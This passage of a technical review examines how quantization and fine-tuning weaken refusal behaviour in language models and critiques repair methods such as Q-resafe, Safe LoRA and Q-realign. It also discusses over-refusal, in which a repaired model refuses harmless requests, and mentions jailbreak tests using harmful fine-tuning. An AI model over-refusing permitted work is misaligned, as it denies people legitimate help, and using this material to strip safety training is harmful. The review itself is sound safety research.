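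A variant for AWQ comes closer to testing for local damage because it involves no training. It keeps the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. AWQ alone raised Llama's attack success rate by 4.5 to 17.3 points, depending on how the model sampled its replies. With the variant, the rates for both Llama and Gemma stayed within 1.3 points of the original models' rates in all six sampling settings.

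This test may have kept most of the weights at 16 bits, which weakens its result. Chen and colleagues don't report the share they protected in this variant, but their default is 60%. At that share, the model would average 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, far more than 4, so its small loss of safety would be unsurprising. A far more informative test would protect only 1% of the weights, chosen by score in one copy of the model and at random in another.

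The importance score that Q-resafe uses, which comes from research on pruning, may also not find the right weights. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, disturbed Llama-3-8B-Instruct one layer at a time, by rounding and by random noise, and measured how much its loss on safety examples rose. They selected layers 12, 24, 29 and 31 as the most sensitive, whereas the importance score selected layers 13 to 16.

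### Pulling adapters back towards the aligned model

Safe LoRA repairs a model after fine-tuning and needs no data. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's in each layer, which gives an "alignment matrix" $V$. They then compare the adapter's update $\Delta W$ with a transformed version of it:

$$C\,\Delta W, \qquad C = \frac{V V^{\top}}{\lVert V \rVert_F}$$

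where $\lVert V \rVert_F$ is the overall length of $V$. If the cosine similarity between the two falls below a threshold, the transformed version replaces the update. The idea is that a dissimilar update has strayed from the directions that alignment used.

After this repair, a Llama-2-7B-Chat model trained on 100 harmful examples scored 1.055 on a five-point scale where 1 is harmless. The repair needed to change about 11% of its layers, compared with up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Hsu and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly each model was aligned. However, they trained Llama 3 on the harmful data with a learning rate of 0.001, twenty times the rate for Llama 2, so it may have needed more repair because the training did more damage.

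The algebra also suggests a simpler explanation of why the method works. Hsu and colleagues present $C$ as a fast approximation to the exact projection $V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$. In Llama-2-7B the adapted matrices are square, and $V$, the difference between two trained matrices, almost certainly has full rank. The exact projection is then the identity matrix, which leaves every update unchanged, so $C$ must work in some way other than by approximating it.

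Multiplying by $C$ shrinks the update. For a $d \times d$ layer, the average factor by which $C$ scales a direction is $\lVert V \rVert_F / d$, which equals the typical size of an entry in $V$. If alignment changed a typical weight by 0.001, the update would shrink a thousandfold in an average direction. Only the few strongest directions of $V$ would avoid this. With weight changes of that size in a 4096 by 4096 layer, a direction that accounted for a quarter of $\lVert V \rVert_F^2$ would have a factor of about 1. Safe LoRA may therefore come close to deleting the adapter in the selected layers. Comparing it with simply removing the adapter from those layers would show whether the alignment matrix adds anything.

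Deleting part of an adapter should also remove some of what the model learned about the task, and an independent test found this in Llama models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared LoRA and Safe LoRA on four tasks and four models, choosing the most accurate checkpoint for each. Models trained with Safe LoRA gave fewer harmful replies than those trained with LoRA in 11 of the 16 comparisons and more in 5. They were less accurate in 11 and more accurate in 4. The table shows three contrasting cases.

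| Model and task | Accuracy, LoRA | Safe LoRA | Harmful replies, LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 68.5% | 67.8% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, science | 55.4% | 47.4% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7% | 75.9% | 5.7% | 9.7% |

In the first case, Safe LoRA halves the harm with almost no loss in task performance. In the second, the safer model also learned less, so the comparison again does not hold learning equal. The third model did worse on both measures.

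Safe LoRA did less well in another outside test. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, in five mixes containing between 0 and 20% harmful examples. Safe LoRA lowered the average rate of harmful replies only from 37.3% to 30.5%. Tan and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned Safe LoRA carefully, but this is far from the near-complete protection reported in the original Safe LoRA paper.

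SaLoRA, from 2025, protects the model during fine-tuning instead of afterwards. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe it as trying to preserve the model's activations on safety prompts. They tested only Safe LoRA, so their results don't show whether SaLoRA works better.

### Pushing a compressed model away from its base version

If compression returns a chat model towards its untrained state, a compression tool could resist by steering away from that state. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, built such a tool for models with both weights and activations at 4 bits. At this precision, tools often multiply the activations by a matrix and the weights by its inverse before rounding. The two cancel exactly in the unrounded model, but they spread out the extreme values that make rounding costly. The usual goal in choosing the matrix is to keep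 the output close to the original's. (Delta-Aware Quantization also replaced that kind of goal, with one that preserves the changes from fine-tuning.)

Wee and colleagues instead minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{chat}} \,\Vert\, p_Q) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}} \,\Vert\, p_Q)$$

where $p_Q$ is the compressed model's next-token distribution. The first term pulls it towards the chat model and the second pushes it away from the base model. They apply the pull to the chat model's 500 likeliest tokens and the push to the 500 tokens on which the two models differ most, with $\alpha$ = 0.75. The sample text is 128 passages from Wikipedia, with no safety data.

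They state that the loss over the full vocabulary is lowest when the compressed model matches the chat model exactly. That is wrong for any positive $\alpha$ if the two models differ. Where a minimum exists, it lies at

$$p_Q = \frac{p_{\text{chat}} - \alpha\,p_{\text{base}}}{1-\alpha}$$

which exaggerates whatever chat training changed. Suppose the chat model gives a refusing token 60% and a compliant one 40%, and the base model gives them 20% and 80%. With $\alpha$ = 0.25, the target for the refusing token is 73%, and its margin grows from 0.4 to 1.0 logits. With $\alpha$ = 0.75, the compliant token's numerator is negative, so the loss keeps falling as that token's probability approaches zero. This explains why the full-vocabulary version broke down at $\alpha$ = 1, where perplexity passed 69,000. The version restricted to 500 tokens stayed at about 8.4.

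The method can therefore widen margins beyond those of the original chat model. It is unclear whether it does so for refusals, because the main test, SafetyBench, consists of 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety. The compressed Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1%, compared with 57.5% for the best existing method and 62.6% for the 16-bit chat model. In Qwen2-7B the gain was only 0.3 points, which could be chance. The optimisation took 26 minutes instead of 22 for a 7B model on one data-centre graphics card.

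A gain of 2.6 points is too large to be explained by the sample of questions, but changing the settings moved the score by almost as much. The score was 58.7% with $\alpha$ at 0.2, 58.1% at 0.5 and 60.1% at 0.75. The full-vocabulary pull without the push reached 58.0%. The benchmark is also an imperfect measure of alignment. On its questions about offensiveness, the base model scored 69.4% and the chat model 56.8%, so moving away from the base model doesn't improve safety there. These results are weak evidence that quantization had been undoing safety training.

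### Separating harmful and harmless prompts

Tan and colleagues proposed Q-realign, which uses compression to repair damage from fine-tuning. They found that harmful and harmless prompts produce clearly separate activations in an aligned model, and that the two groups move closer together after fine-tuning. Q-realign tries to separate them again.

The first step is to train a simple linear classifier for each layer of the aligned model, using 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The tool then quantizes the fine-tuned model with adjustable scaling and clipping (a limit on extreme weights). For harmless prompts, it chooses these settings to keep each layer's output unchanged. For harmful ones, it minimises

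$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(w^{\top}h + b)}\right)$$

where $h$ is the layer's activation and $w^{\top}h + b$ is the classifier's score for harmfulness. The loss falls as the activation moves deeper into the harmful side. This stage needs only 150 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones.

Across the five Alpaca mixes, an average of 7.6% of replies were harmful, compared with 37.3% without a defence, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 47.9% to 47.2%. With 10% harmful data, the rate of harmful replies fell from 67.1% to 4.0% in Gemma-2-9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. Repairing a 7B model took about 40 minutes on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. These models used 8-bit weights. A version with 4-bit weights gave harmful replies 13.6% of the time, compared with 8.7% at 8 bits on the same mix.

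Moving the activations on harmful prompts is a deliberate form of the common push $u$ in the margin account, so its success fits that account. But this success doesn't show that fine-tuning weakened refusal by bringing the two groups together, because the same push might also make an undamaged model refuse more, and Tan and colleagues don't report testing one. Their second piece of evidence, refusal rates decoded from intermediate layers, relies on a list of supposed refusal phrases that includes "creativity" and "awesome coffee".

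A much simpler defence is to leave the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and add it when the model is in use. This reduced harmful replies to 12.7% without extra training, which is more than four fifths of Q-realign's improvement. The damaged models could still refuse when instructed to, which also suggests that fine-tuning had made them less likely to refuse without removing their ability to do so.

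### Ordinary safety training and robustness to noise

Liu and colleagues tried to make refusals withstand rounding before it happens. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of ordinary safety training, followed by ten steps of zeroth-order optimization, which needs no gradients. Each step adds random noise $v$ to the weights $\theta$, subtracts the same noise, and compares the two losses:

$$g = \frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\; v$$

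The weights then move against $g$. Here $f$ is the loss on safety examples and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. On average, this minimises the loss over a neighbourhood of the current weights, so it should favour models whose refusals survive small changes to the weights.

The table gives the share of HarmBench's harmful requests that the models fulfilled. In the last three rows, the noise steps changed only a few layers, chosen by Liu and colleagues' sensitivity measure or by a score from pruning research, either SNIP (also used in Q-resafe) or WANDA.

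| Model | 16-bit | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations | Perplexity, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7% | 21.0% | 25.7% | 8.28 |
| After safety training | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% | 9.41 |
| Plus noise steps, all layers | 6.7% | 6.7% | 14.0% | 9.41 |
| Plus noise steps, sensitive layers | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% | 9.42 |
| Plus noise steps, SNIP layers | 7.0% | 11.3% | 16.7% | 9.42 |
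| Plus noise steps, WANDA layers | 7.0% | 13.7% | 19.3% | 9.42 |

Ordinary safety training produced most of the repair, cutting the harm added by 4-bit weights from 10.3 points to 2.3. The margin account predicts this if training moves refusals further from the tipping point. The training also raised perplexity by more than a tenth.

The result from the ten noise steps is less convincing. The percentages fit a test of 300 prompts, so the drop from 9.0% to 6.7% amounts to seven prompts. The steps hardly changed the model: perplexity moved from 9.4069 to 9.4067, and all three attack success rates stayed the same under moderate random weight noise. Yet the four models in the lower rows, nearly identical at 16 bits, range from 6.7% to 13.7% once their weights are rounded to 4 bits. Most likely, tiny changes in the weights gave each model a different rounding error. That fits Kaya's finding that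 the effect depends on the build, and it means the 2.3-point drop could be luck.

Liu and colleagues report that ten further steps of ordinary training did worse than the noise steps, but this comparison has the same weakness. Rounding each model several times, with different sample text or slightly different group boundaries, would show whether the benefit is real. The noise steps are at least quick, taking 152 seconds compared with 1,147 for the safety training.

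The same experiments add to the evidence that the size of the change to the weights doesn't alone determine the damage to safety. Random noise that raised the original Llama's perplexity from 8.3 to 20.8 raised its attack success by 6 points. Rounding its weights to 4 bits raised perplexity only to 9.0 but raised attack success by 10.3 points. In Qwen2-7B, the same rounding lowered attack success from 29.7% to 27.7%, so rounding isn't always more harmful than noise.

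### Refusing more of everything

Chen, Wee, Tan, Liu and their colleagues all report some measure of general ability or task accuracy, but none of them report how often the repaired models refuse harmless requests, so over-refusal may account for some of the gains. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used the 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest to test Safe LoRA but left out the 250 safe ones. Adding those safe prompts to any of these studies would take little extra work.

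General benchmarks can't replace a test for over-refusal. When Tan and colleagues calibrated only on harmful prompts, harmful replies fell sharply because the model had become incoherent, which an accuracy test would catch. But a model that refused every question about poisons, including how to store bleach safely, could keep its MMLU score and look like a successful repair.

There has also been little testing against jailbreaks. A model repaired with Q-resafe still complied with 13.6% of harmful requests when Chen and colleagues trained it on identity-shifting examples and told it to be absolutely obedient. Wee and colleagues report better resistance to attacks for one model, Qwen2-7B, while Tan and colleagues tested only direct requests. Wee and colleagues also criticise Q-resafe for needing extra data, but they didn't test it against their own method.
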